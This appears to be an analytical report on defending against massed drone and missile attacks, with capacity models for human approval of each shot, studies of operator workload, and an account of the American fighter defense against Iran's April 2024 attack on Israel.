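# Defense against massed drone attacks and the role of human fire control

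## How massed drone attacks are fought off and where people decide

In a massed drone attack, dozens or hundreds of cheap, explosive-carrying aircraft fly at a defended area, close enough together to strain the people and weapons that protect it. Each drone destroys itself on its target. Russia began launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022. Iran launched them at Israel in April 2024 and at the Arab states of the Gulf in March 2026. Defenders try to stop the drones with missiles, guns, fighter aircraft and small ramming drones, and they jam the satellite signals the attacking drones use to navigate.

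In most of these defenses, a person decides at some point whether the defense may fire on an object in the sky. One argument for autonomous weapons is that when enough drones arrive together, nobody can approve each shot in time, so the defense must let machines fire by themselves or lose. Judging this argument requires knowing how the attacks work, which steps of a defense need a person, and how to interpret success and cost figures that are easy to misread.

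### Saturation attacks and swarms

In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive at once than the defense can engage in the time available. How many drones this takes depends on the defense and on how quickly they arrive. A defense that can handle fifty drones spread over a night may fail against fifty in half a minute. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a monthly analysis of Russian air strikes, Welsch reports that bursts of up to 50 drones within 30 seconds are not uncommon over the Black Sea.

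A swarm, by contrast, is a group of drones that share information and coordinate with each other in flight. Zak Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Defence and Security that the drones in a swarm communicate and make collective decisions. That definition depends on software rather than numbers, so even two drones could qualify. An essay in War on the Rocks uses a stricter definition, under which the group must also adapt in real time with no central controller. *Defining the Swarm*, from the NATO-affiliated air power centre JAPCC, would instead start from how the group looks from outside. How the drones work matters more to a defender than how they look, because a swarm can steer around a gun that has just opened fire, while drones on separate preset routes keep flying into its fire.

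News reports have long confused swarms with mass launches. When 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, some outlets reported the first swarm attack, but Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* called it a loose formation. The big campaigns since then have also been mass launches rather than swarms. In 2026 Iran sent thousands of drones along pre-programmed paths, according to *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Russia's first Shaheds had no radio link, so they could not communicate with each other.

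The Russian case has since become less clear-cut. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Russia began fitting its drones with mesh radios in the summer of 2025, so that each drone relays signals for its neighbors, and that by early 2026 operators on the ground could watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. The drones now form a network, but human operators make the decisions, so the system is closer to a fleet of remotely piloted aircraft than to a swarm. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* points to a likely next stage, in which one operator controls a salvo of drones that have some automatic responses to threats.

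It is harder to say how often these mass launches have saturated a defense. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 519 drones on the night of 26–27 December 2025 and scored 25 hits. Attacks with 100 to 200 drones in a day did far better at times, with 40 to 50% hitting. Part of the reason is that the big attacks fly deep into the country, while many of the smaller ones strike near the front. Big attacks also contain more decoys, cheap drones with little or no warhead that Russia sends to draw fire. Anokhin thinks the main purpose of the big attacks is to exhaust the air defense so that the far more expensive missiles get through. If so, the drones' hit rate is a poor measure of success.

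### Slow drones and fast missiles

The standard Shahed-136, built in Russia as the Geran-2, is a propeller-driven drone about 3.5 m long with a piston engine. CSIS puts its range at 1,000 to 2,500 km and its cost at $20,000 to $50,000. The original version uses a satellite receiver to follow a preset route to a fixed coordinate. When jamming interrupts the signal, an inertial unit, which senses the drone's own motion, keeps it from straying too far. Because this version cannot detect targets, it is usually used against stationary ones, such as power stations, depots, ports and buildings.

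Cruise missiles also fly under engine power, but much faster and with a bigger warhead. A ballistic missile climbs on a rocket, coasts in a high arc and comes down at several times the speed of sound. The flight times below are calculated from typical speeds, except for the ballistic missile's, which is a rough figure for that range.

| Weapon | Speed | Time to cover 1,000 km | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
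| Shahed-136 / Geran-2 | 150–180 km/h | 5.5 to 6.5 hours | 20–50 kg; up to about 100 kg in some Russian versions |
| Subsonic cruise missile | about 800 km/h | about 75 minutes | 400–500 kg (Russian types) |
| Ballistic missile | several times the speed of sound | about 10 minutes | 400–500 kg (Russian types) |

Russia has also fielded jet-powered versions. The 2026 Geran-4 has a top speed of about 500 km/h, which cuts the same flight to two hours or a little more.

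So a defender usually has hours of warning that Shaheds are coming, but much less time to use any one weapon. A drone flying at 180 km/h directly over a gun with a 2 km range stays in range for 80 seconds.

### From detection to a hit

An engagement, the sequence from noticing a target to destroying or missing it, has roughly eight steps. When a Geran drone crosses into Ukraine at night, a sensor first detects it by radar echo or by sound. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* describes one Ukrainian network, Sky Fortress, as nearly 10,000 mobile phones on two-meter poles with their microphones on. The second step, tracking, combines successive detections into a position, course and speed. Operators at the Sky Fortress command post do this by triangulation, while in larger systems software does it by merging radar, acoustic and optical data into one picture.

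Then software or a person must identify the track, which may be an armed drone, a decoy, an airliner or a friendly jet. Software compares speed, height and route, and sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. People decide the doubtful cases, and they can be wrong. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* recounts that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters during the first week of Iran's Gulf campaign.

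The fourth step is to choose a gun, missile or interceptor that can reach the target in time and is worth using on it. Battle-management software can rank the threats and propose a weapon for each. A person with the authority then approves, and a crew fires the weapon or switches on a jammer. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* summarizes a 2026 American handbook on small drones, which treats shooting a drone down as the last resort, after denying it a useful target and disrupting it.

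Guidance is the seventh step, and the division of labor between people and machines varies most here. An air-defense missile steers itself or follows radar guidance. A machine-gunner aims by hand, and the pilot of an interceptor drone watches a video feed. So the cheapest weapons tend to need the most human labor. Where crews are short, flying or aiming may limit the defense, while approval takes only a moment.

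Last, the defense checks the result and shoots again if necessary. Checking before firing again can save many interceptors. If 100 missiles are coming, each interceptor has a 90% chance of a kill, and misses are independent, then firing one interceptor at each missile lets ten through on average. Firing two at each lets one through and uses 200 interceptors. Firing one at each, checking, and firing again only at the survivors also lets one through, but uses about 110. Defenders often have no time to check when the target is a ballistic missile, so they fire two or more interceptors at once, as Panter notes in *Missile Defense*. They more often have time to check when the target is a slow drone.

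### Degrees of human control

At one end of the range of human control, a person flies the weapon, as Ukraine's interceptor drone crews mostly do. By the end of winter 2026, these crews accounted for about 30% of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed, according to an air force colonel quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026).

A person can also approve each target and leave the rest to the machine. The American Patriot system works this way in its semi-automatic mode. The computer tracks and ranks the targets and recommends a launch, an operator authorizes it, and the missile flies itself.

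People can also approve a whole class of targets in advance. On US Navy ships with the Aegis combat system, a crew can enter rules that define the class, for example anything above a given speed and below a given height on a given bearing, and let the system engage whatever matches. The crew then uses its judgment in deciding how narrowly to write the rules and when to switch them on.

There is no sharp line between that and supervised autonomous engagement, where the system selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that warships carry against missiles in the last seconds of their flight, can work this way. In early 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a mile. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* describes the incident but does not specify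 whether the gun was in its automatic mode.

The clearest example of a system that fires without human supervision is an attack weapon, Israel's Harpy drone. It flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar it finds, without a person approving that particular target. Iran's engineers began the Shahed line by copying the Harpy and adding satellite navigation. The Shahed is less autonomous than the Harpy because a person picks its target before launch.

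News reports often use "autonomous" to mean much less than this. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* describes "autonomous terminal guidance" on the Geran-4, which keeps the drone tracking its existing target if the radio link fails during the final approach. Some interceptor drones have a similar function, in which software steers the last part of the flight after a person has chosen the target. Legal definitions draw the lines differently, but the useful test for judging whether human approval slows a defense is whether a person or software selected the target.

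### Layers, magazines and cost

No single weapon suits all these threats, so defenders layer several kinds by range, height and target, allowing one to engage what another misses. Ukraine sends interceptor drones and gun crews against cheap drones and saves its Patriots for cruise and ballistic missiles. When the threats arrive together, commanders may have to choose what to let through. Panter suggests Israel did so in October 2024, leaving some Iranian missiles to fall on air bases while it protected populated areas.

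How long any layer of defense can keep firing depends on its magazine depth, the number of shots it has before it must reload or resupply. An American destroyer has about 90 launch cells, some of which hold weapons other than interceptors, and it must return to port to refill them. Stockpiles are also limited. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran used up a large share of the world's ballistic missile interceptors, Welsch notes, and Ukraine's stock of Patriot missiles was shrinking. Approving shots faster would not help a defender that has run out of interceptors.

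The cost-exchange ratio divides what the defender spends to stop one weapon by what that weapon cost the attacker. Using a Patriot missile that costs about $4 million against a Shahed that costs $20,000 to $50,000 gives a ratio between 80 and 200. A Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs $2,000 to $4,000 gives a ratio between 0.04 and 0.2, but this assumes every interceptor hits and leaves out the cost of crews and radars. Ukrainian officials claim success rates of just over 60%, so if every miss loses the interceptor, each kill costs up to two-thirds more.

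The cost ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender was protecting. JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* calculates ratios from 2:1 to 100:1 against the navies in the Red Sea and argues that the analysis should count the ships and trade routes saved. The Gravely's shells were probably cheaper than the missile they destroyed, but using them meant letting it come within a mile of a $2 billion ship and its crew. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* adds that interceptors also deter bombers from coming. These are good objections to judging a single shot by its price, but they are weaker over a campaign of months, when what matters is how long the defender can keep buying munitions. CSIS concedes that the United States could not keep intercepting every Houthi missile indefinitely.

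### What an interception rate leaves out

The interception rate is the share of launched or detected weapons that a defender reports as shot down, jammed or otherwise stopped. Ukraine's General Staff gave a rate of about 83% for drones in the week of 22–28 November 2026. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives separate rates of 77.4% for 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds and 91% for other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that 255 jet-powered Shaheds and roughly 70 other drones got past the defense. A combined rate for drones and missiles hides even larger differences. In May 2026, by Welsch's figures, Ukraine stopped 91.5% of drones, 78% of cruise missiles and 26% of ballistic missiles. Because drones made up nearly all of the launches, a combined rate would have been close to the drone rate.

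Decoys inflate the interception rate, because shooting one down counts as an interception but protects nothing directly. It also uses up ammunition. Of the 5,131 drones that Russia launched in December 2025, only 3,065 were strike drones. Anokhin's figure of 886 hits is 17% of all launches but 29% of strike drones.

The published rate also counts jammed drones as stopped. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming neutralized nearly half the Gerans on some nights. Jamming is effective and cheap, but including it means the rate can greatly overstate how many drones the guns and interceptors could have stopped by themselves. Welsch estimates that a quarter of the drones not intercepted in May 2026 missed anyway. In Anokhin's table, hits and interceptions add up to total launches in every month, which leaves no room for misses.

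Interception rates also use different totals. Ukraine reports the number of drones launched, while the Gulf figures that CSIS collected include only detected drones, which makes the defense look better because drones that no sensor noticed are left out. Nearly all of these numbers come from the defending side, including the 99% that Israel's military claimed for April 2024, and independent analysts of the war in Ukraine rely on official counts for much of their data. Some counts are also published before an attack is over. On 24 November 2026, the Ukrainian air force announced that 73 of 96 drones had been stopped while several were still in the air, according to UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 drones, including 64 jet-powered ones* (2026).

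Even when an interception rate is accurate, a small drop in it can mean a large increase in the share of drones that get through and cause damage. Between June and July 2026, Ukraine's drone interception rate fell from 90.1% to 86.8%, so the share getting past the defense rose by a third, from 9.9% to 13.2%.

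## How many targets a crew can handle

The argument that defenses must fire without waiting for people depends on speed. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, an article on a new interceptor drone, calls the problem arithmetic, because a person can process only so many targets a minute and an attacker can always send more. The problem should get worse as the rest of the defense improves and human approval becomes the slowest step. A defender can buy more launchers, better radars and faster computers, but a trained person will take about as long to judge a target next year as this year.

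The argument assumes that the weapons could fire faster if nobody had to approve each shot. A short calculation shows when that is true.

### People, launchers and ammunition

A defender's time to act, T, runs from the moment it detects a drone to the last moment when it can safely destroy it:

T = (detection distance − last safe interception distance) / speed

If m people share the targets and each needs h seconds per target, together they can handle m·T/h targets in T seconds. In the same time, L launchers that each need c seconds between shots can fire L·T/c shots, if the magazine's M shots don't run out first. With one shot per target, the number of targets the defense can engage is the smallest of m·T/h, L·T/c and M.

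Suppose a radar detects targets 20 km away and the defense must destroy them at least 2 km away, which leaves 18 km. A standard Shahed at 180 km/h covers that distance in 360 seconds, a jet-powered drone at 400 km/h in 162 seconds and a cruise missile at 800 km/h in 81 seconds. The table shows how many targets each part of the defense could handle, rounded down. All the values in the left-hand column are assumptions.

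| Part of the defense | 180 km/h | 400 km/h | 800 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot flying interceptor drones, 300 s per pursuit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One person approving targets, 15 s each | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| One person approving groups of ten, 30 s per group | 120 | 50 | 20 |
| Two launchers, 20 s between shots | 36 | 16 | 8 |
| A magazine of 16 missiles | 16 | 16 | 16 |

With one person approving each missile shot, this battery can engage 16 slow drones, 10 jet-powered drones or 5 cruise missiles. Against the slow drones it runs out of missiles first, as some American fighter crews did in April 2024, so removing the approval step would not increase the total. Approval sets the limit for the faster targets, and removing it would raise the totals to 16 jet-powered drones or 8 cruise missiles. A second approver would raise them just as much, because two people could approve shots at 21 jet-powered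 drones or 10 cruise missiles, more than the weapons can engage.

The case for autonomy is stronger for a bigger battery. Ten launchers with 100 missiles could engage 40 cruise missiles in 81 seconds, but it would take eight approvers to keep up, and they would have to divide the targets so that no two of them fired at the same one. Duplicate engagements were also a concern in a US Army test at Yuma Proving Ground in June 2024, where more than 40 drones converged on a defended area in each session. *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration* (Lacdan, 2024) quotes the colonel in charge of acquisition as saying that a defense facing so many drones has to rank them and avoid engaging the same one repeatedly. The Army did not publish how well each of the nine systems performed.

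Software can do much of the work of dividing targets among defenders. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) describes a method that ranks attacking drones by how soon each would reach the protected zone, allows for unreliable sensors, and assigns a defender to each drone. It reassigns defenders as the situation changes, but limits how often they switch. Pandey and Muniraj prove that the defenders will make their first capture within a finite time after detection, which is a weak guarantee against forty drones. The method also speeds up only the choice of weapon, and a person may still have to approve the shot.

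Earlier detection also gives people more time. If sensors farther out pick up the slow drones at 100 km, T rises to 1,960 seconds and one person could approve 130 of them, because they can approve a target before it is within range of any weapon. But they would have to judge each target sooner, with less information. The model also leaves out the time a weapon takes to reach its target. An interceptor drone flying at 300 km/h needs 24 seconds to cover the last 2 km, which would reduce the 24 approvals in the table to 22.

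### How long a decision takes

Some experimental evidence supports the assumed 15 seconds per approval. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) asked volunteers to label objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. The volunteers clicked on each object to see its speed, altitude, origin, radio emissions and other details, then followed a decision tree to choose the label. In preliminary trials this took 9 to 15 seconds per object. At 9 seconds, one approver in the example above could approve 40, 18 or 9 targets instead of 24, 10 or 5.

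A volunteer who followed the decision tree without mistakes would still catch only 87% of hostile objects and would label 4.6% of harmless ones hostile. In the main experiment, each volunteer had two minutes to judge 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and the software labeled any unfinished ones at random. A simple model assumes that people take 12 seconds per object and so finish at most ten. In that model, going from 10 objects to 15 cuts the share of hostile objects caught from 87% to about 75% and raises the share of harmless objects labeled hostile from under 5% to about 20%. The measured rates were within ten percentage points of the model's.

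So most of the extra errors probably came from running out of time, as m·T/h assumes, rather than from judging each object less carefully. But the experiment may overstate how much people can handle, because the researchers discarded the results of the slowest people, the 10 of 28 volunteers who had completed less than 55% of their tasks. The volunteers were members of the public with a median age of 26. An air-defense crew would have more training, but it would also know that a wrong answer could kill a friendly pilot.

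Better displays can shorten each decision. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws on trials of existing counter-drone systems and notes that operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect, classify, escalate and respond. It recommends that selecting a track should also point a camera at it, and that the display should show the latest image, the track's history and any radio identification together. It also recommends grouping the less urgent tracks when many appear at once. The paper reports that such features speed up decisions but gives no times or error rates. If this is right, part of h is time spent searching through windows and menus, which software can remove without taking the decision away from the person.

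Software can also make some of the decisions. Kaza and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 30 objects per round and valid results from 14 new volunteers. The software labeled most of the objects using a cruder decision tree, which caught 81% of hostile objects and mislabeled 18% of non-hostile ones. It referred the remaining objects to the volunteer, choosing them either at random or by calculating where human judgment would help most. The calculated choice led to clearly less serious errors. The volunteer rarely saw more than nine objects in a round, so this method handles three times as many objects mainly because software usually judges at least 21 of the 30 alone. In a real defense, this would remove human approval for most targets.

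### When software does the flying

The largest gap in the table is between flying an interceptor and approving a target. At 300 seconds per pursuit, one pilot can stop about one slow drone and no fast ones. If software does the flying and the person only picks the target, that person could handle 24 slow drones, provided enough interceptors are ready to launch. The drone in Defence Blog's article works roughly this way. An operator picks a target on a live display and orders the strike, and the drone then flies to it, recognizes it and homes in. Ukraine's defense minister said this automates 95% of the process, but the percentage of steps automated does not show how many more drones a crew can stop.

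It is less clear how many interceptors one person can supervise. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and military operations, cites the American research agency DARPA's 2019 description of the usual practice for military drones, at least one operator per aircraft. Researchers call the number of robots one person can manage the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a standard formula:

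fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage ten. Earlier studies cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) put the practical number at 8 to 12 robots.

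Cummings and Mitchell argue that the formula is too optimistic because it leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the operator. They had 12 people each supervise four simulated attack drones, with different amounts of help from software. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67%. Only three people used each level of automation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if most of the delay comes from not noticing, a display that draws attention to the drone that needs it may help more than faster decisions. However, one version of the software recommended ways to avoid busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

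More recent studies with more autonomous robots give much higher numbers. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines field exercises at US Army urban training sites in which one person supervised about 100 robots. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play" for the swarm to carry out and made small adjustments to it, rather than driving each vehicle. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the missions still succeeded.

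*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) compared six pilots from the delivery company Wing supervising about 30 simulated delivery drones with the same pilots supervising about 76. Their workload, estimated from heart rate, breathing, eye movements and other measurements, generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two fleet sizes. The researchers' computer model had predicted overload in both conditions. They conclude that the results debunk the theory that more drones mean worse performance, but that is a strong claim to base on six pilots. Every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, so practice may have made up for the extra load. A few pilots also failed to pause deliveries in time after the weather turned bad, probably because they had not noticed the change.

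These studies are good evidence that one person could supervise dozens of interceptors that fly themselves. They are weaker evidence about how many targets one person could approve, because the participants supervised friendly robots that, unlike attacking drones, reported where they were and what they were doing.

The field exercises most resemble group approval, since one order covered many robots. In air defense, a person might approve ten tracks together because they are flying at the same speed and height along the same route. Even if judging the group takes 30 seconds instead of 15, one person could clear 120 slow drones, 50 jet-powered ones or 20 cruise missiles, more than the example battery could shoot at. But one mistake would apply to the whole group, and if one of the ten tracks were a friendly aircraft, the person would have approved firing on it.

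### Several shots at one target

So far the calculation has allowed one shot per target, but many shots miss. If each shot has a probability p of destroying the target and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of s shots succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^s

If each shot has a 60% chance of stopping a drone, close to the success rate that Ukrainian officials claim for interceptor drones, two shots have an 84% chance of stopping it and three have about 94%. With two shots at each of ten drones, the chance of stopping all ten is only 17%, and with three shots each it is 52%. These figures assume that the shots are independent, but real shots are not fully independent. If the first missile missed because the radar track was wrong, the second will probably miss too.

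Firing more shots at each target uses up the weapons sooner, which makes approval less likely to be the bottleneck. If the example battery fires two missiles at every target, its launchers can engage 18 slow drones, eight jet-powered drones or four cruise missiles, but its magazine holds enough for only eight targets. The battery can therefore engage eight drones of either type or four cruise missiles. One person can approve more targets than that in each case, as long as one approval covers both shots.

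Firing twice at each drone is not always sensible. If a crew has 16 missiles to use against 16 slow drones, and each missile has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, firing one at each drone would destroy 9.6 on average. Firing two at each of eight drones would destroy only 6.7 on average, and the crew would not fire at the other eight. The second approach makes sense if the eight targeted drones are heading for something much more valuable than the others are.

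### Why bursts are harder than the average suggests

A person who needs 15 seconds to approve each target can approve four a minute, or 240 an hour. Approving fire on all 519 drones that Russia launched on the night of 26–27 December 2025 would have taken that person about two hours and ten minutes. Even for an attack that large, the approvals would fit within a night. But each drone has to be dealt with during the few minutes when the defense can still stop it, and an hour of quiet beforehand does not help.

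Over the Black Sea, up to 50 drones can arrive within 30 seconds. If all 50 arrived at once and were slow, the approver in the example would approve fire on 24 before they came within 2 km and would not get to the other 26. If the same 50 arrived evenly over eight hours, the approver would have nearly ten minutes for each. The supply of missiles also limits how many drones the crew can stop. The example battery has 16, so at one missile per target, at least 34 of the 50 would get past it even if no approval were needed. If the drones flew at 400 km/h, removing approval would raise the number engaged from 10 to 16.

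Delays can build up even without such an extreme burst. If drones arrive at random and each approval takes 15 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 18 seconds when the approver is busy 70% of the time. At 95%, the average wait is over 140 seconds, which is nearly all the time available against a jet-powered drone. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance also dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. So to cope with bursts, a defense needs approvers who are idle for much of the night.

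A sudden rise may also make people less accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its color. Changes of two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. When the number jumped by eight, people did worse than those who had already been watching the larger number. Several said they felt panicked or stressed. The researchers had not set out to test this effect on accuracy, and reporting the color of a missing drone is much simpler than deciding whether to fire. Still, the result suggests that h may rise during a burst, when a low h matters most.

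### Firing unless someone objects

If no human has to approve engagements, the m·T/h limit no longer applies, and only the launchers and the magazine limit the defense. Under supervised autonomous engagement, however, a person is still supposed to watch and stop mistakes. If that person checks every target, m·T/h limits how many they can check.

In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself when preset rules allowed it, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action. Even then, counting the time lost to waiting and inattention cut the predicted fan-out (the number of vehicles one operator can control) by 36%. If 50 drones arrived over 30 seconds and a supervisor had 30 seconds after each one appeared to veto firing on it, a supervisor who needed 15 seconds per target could examine about four. The supervisor could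 still halt all firing with a single command, for example after learning that a friendly aircraft had entered the area. That protects against a danger someone has noticed, but the software would still have chosen nearly all of the targets without anyone checking them.

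## The Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024

On the night of 13–14 April 2024, Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time, launching more than 300 drones and missiles. American fighter crews met many of the drones over the desert and decided for themselves when to fire. Several later described the night in interviews, which make it possible to estimate how long they spent on each target and to see what stopped them from shooting down more.

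### What Iran launched and who was waiting

Iran was retaliating for an Israeli air strike on 1 April that killed senior officers at its consulate in Damascus. Counts of the weapons it launched differ. Carter and Kagan (2024), in *Iran’s Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now*, use the Israeli military's figures of about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. The Modern War Institute gives 185, 36 and 110. Armed groups allied with Iran also fired from Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen. In CSIS's *Israel’s Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024), Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defense organization, puts the night's total at more than 550 objects.

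Iran launched the drones first and the cruise missiles a few hours later, and also fired two salvos of ballistic missiles, according to the Washington Institute's *How Sustainable Are Defense and Deterrence Methods in Light of Iran’s Attack?*. The Modern War Institute puts the drones' flight at nearly nine hours, longer than a direct flight of 1,000 km would take. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, which draws on interviews with American personnel, reports that later drones took detours through Saudi Arabia, or out over the Mediterranean and back. Carter and Kagan think Iran timed the launches so that everything would arrive together and the slower weapons would distract the defense from the ballistic missiles.

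The defenders expected an attack. The 494th Fighter Squadron, an American F-15E unit, had been on alert for a week or more, with at least two jets in the air and other crews ready to take off within 30 minutes. Major Benjamin Coffey, who commanded the squadron's mission from the air, recalls in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Dangerous Game* (2025) that he had been told to expect almost 200 low-flying threats and did not quite believe it. One person told the Foreign Policy Research Institute that American forces had prepared for 120 ballistic missiles but that intelligence had not expected Iran to launch so many.

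American officers coordinated the coalition from Al Udeid air base in Qatar. American, British and French fighters hunted drones, and Jordan shot down weapons that crossed its airspace. Gordon's *Fighters Knock Down Drones Headed for Israel* reports that two American destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean shot down four to six ballistic missiles and that a Patriot battery at Erbil, in northern Iraq, shot down one. Israel used its own aircraft and three ground-based systems: Iron Dome at short range, David's Sling at medium range and Arrow against long-range ballistic missiles. Coordination with Israel was basic. The Americans planned their fighter defense separately from Israel's, and Israeli pilots did not share a radio frequency with the coalition.

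### Telling a drone from a car

American planners guessed correctly that most of the drones would cross Iraq and the area where Iraq, Syria and Jordan meet. They divided the expected routes into three corridors and put four fighters in each. The F-15Es in the northern and middle corridors carried eight air-to-air missiles apiece, and the F-16s in the southern corridor carried six.

A crew arriving in its corridor first swept the airspace with radar. The drones were hard to pick out because they dropped below 100 feet (30 m) in areas where they might meet defenses and flew at about the speed of a fast car, so a radar contact near a road could be a car. The crew checked a moving map for roads, then used an infrared camera in a pod under the aircraft to look for headlights or the shape of a vehicle. If the contact was a drone and the rules of engagement allowed it, they fired.

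In some places, one check helped identify many targets. Coffey and his weapons officer, Captain Lacie Hester, picked up 20 to 30 contacts in their first sweep. Hester saw that the area was open desert with no roads, so all of them had to be drones, as Coffey recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silver Star Airpower* (2025). They still had to choose and shoot the targets one at a time, but did not have to identify each one from scratch.

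Crews from a second F-15E unit, the 335th Fighter Squadron, had a harder job over northern Iraq, where friendly helicopters were flying at the same height and speed as the drones. They knew that American F-15s had shot down two American helicopters in the same region in 1994. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Murphy, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From North Carolina to Shooting Down Drones in 22 Hours* that they had to check every target before firing. They also tried to shoot only over empty ground, but when the first burning drones fell, the headlights of 10 to 20 trucks came on below as people drove away from the debris. So the crews knew much less about who was on the ground than about what was in the air.

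Good radar shortened the search. The American fighters had radars that steer their beams electronically and can search a wide area quickly. The British jets had older radars with a moving antenna. These could find such slow drones only if the crew turned off the filter that hides slow objects, and the radar then showed everything that moved. American crews located drones for the British and sent them the positions over a data link. Israel similarly used F-35s to find drones for its F-15s and F-16s to shoot. It also sent attack helicopters armed with guns and rockets.

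### Who gave permission to fire

The crews did not ask commanders in Qatar for permission to shoot each drone. Three generals had visited the 494th during its deployment to explain their goals, the risks crews could take and the limits. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Causey, a weapons officer who flew that night, says the generals never second-guessed the squadron's earlier shots. In the months before April, its crews had practiced applying the rules of engagement to different situations and watched recordings of previous shootdowns.

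This delegation mattered because headquarters could not follow the fight in real time. Major Clayton Wicks was watching the command network on the ground, and the only message to get through was a short report that an F-16 had run out of missiles. He realized that command and control could not keep up with the shooting. If each shot had needed approval over that network, approval could well have become the bottleneck, though a human would have made the decision either way.

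The trailer for a film about the night offers some evidence of how quickly crews decided. In it, one airman recalls a crew firing within about 20 seconds of its first radar lock. Another, the least experienced in his formation, recalls announcing his target over the radio so that someone could tell him not to shoot. Nobody objected, and he fired. The 20 seconds are close to the 15 seconds per approval assumed in the capacity model, although the crew may have done some of the identification before the lock.

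The two crew members of each F-15E split the work. One flew close to the ground in the dark and worked the radar while the other used the camera pod and talked to other aircraft. In *Gallantry under fire* (Brown, 2024), Causey describes calling out the target, shooting and confirming the kill before going on to the next. Set procedures and constant radio contact kept two aircraft from wasting missiles on the same drone.

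### Out of missiles

Most of the 494th's aircraft fired all their missiles in about 20 minutes, while the 335th took about 45. Its pilots spent some of that time recovering from the previous shot, because the launch flash blinded those wearing night-vision goggles and forced them to fly on instruments until they could see again.

Eight F-15Es with eight missiles each and four F-16s with six each carried 88 missiles between them:

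(8 × 8) + (4 × 6) = 88

If each of the 88 missiles in this first load had destroyed a drone, they would have stopped 52% of 170 drones or 48% of 185. The real share must have been lower because some missiles missed and a few failed to leave the aircraft. The 335th claimed two dozen drones over the night. If its four aircraft shot them all down with their first 32 missiles, three in four missiles hit. At that rate, 88 missiles would stop 66 drones, well under half of either total.

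But more than 88 missiles were available over the whole night, since Brown reports that the 494th alone launched 14 F-15E sorties. The American military credited its forces with destroying more than 80 drones. Warrior Maven quotes a Pentagon spokesman who also mentioned seven drones destroyed on the ground in Yemen before launch. The total may include these seven, which air defenses did not shoot down.

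When the missiles ran out, some crews tried the laser-guided bombs they were carrying for possible ground targets. The squadron had discussed using one against a drone. Causey dropped the first, keeping his laser on the drone as he would on a moving car. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How F-15s Tried to Take Down Iranian Drones with Laser-Guided Bombs* (2025), he saw a large explosion and thought he had hit it, until the drone flew out of the cloud. Two other crews missed by more. Coffey then had the crews stop, because a stray bomb could have had political consequences that he did not think a flight crew should risk.

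The gun was little better. The squadron had decided beforehand to use it only in exceptional circumstances, because a crew has to fly low and close to hit a small drone near the ground at night. Coffey and Hester fired theirs on their second flight, after again using up their missiles, but the gun had limited effect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Did We Do Enough?'*. They then went back to directing other aircraft.

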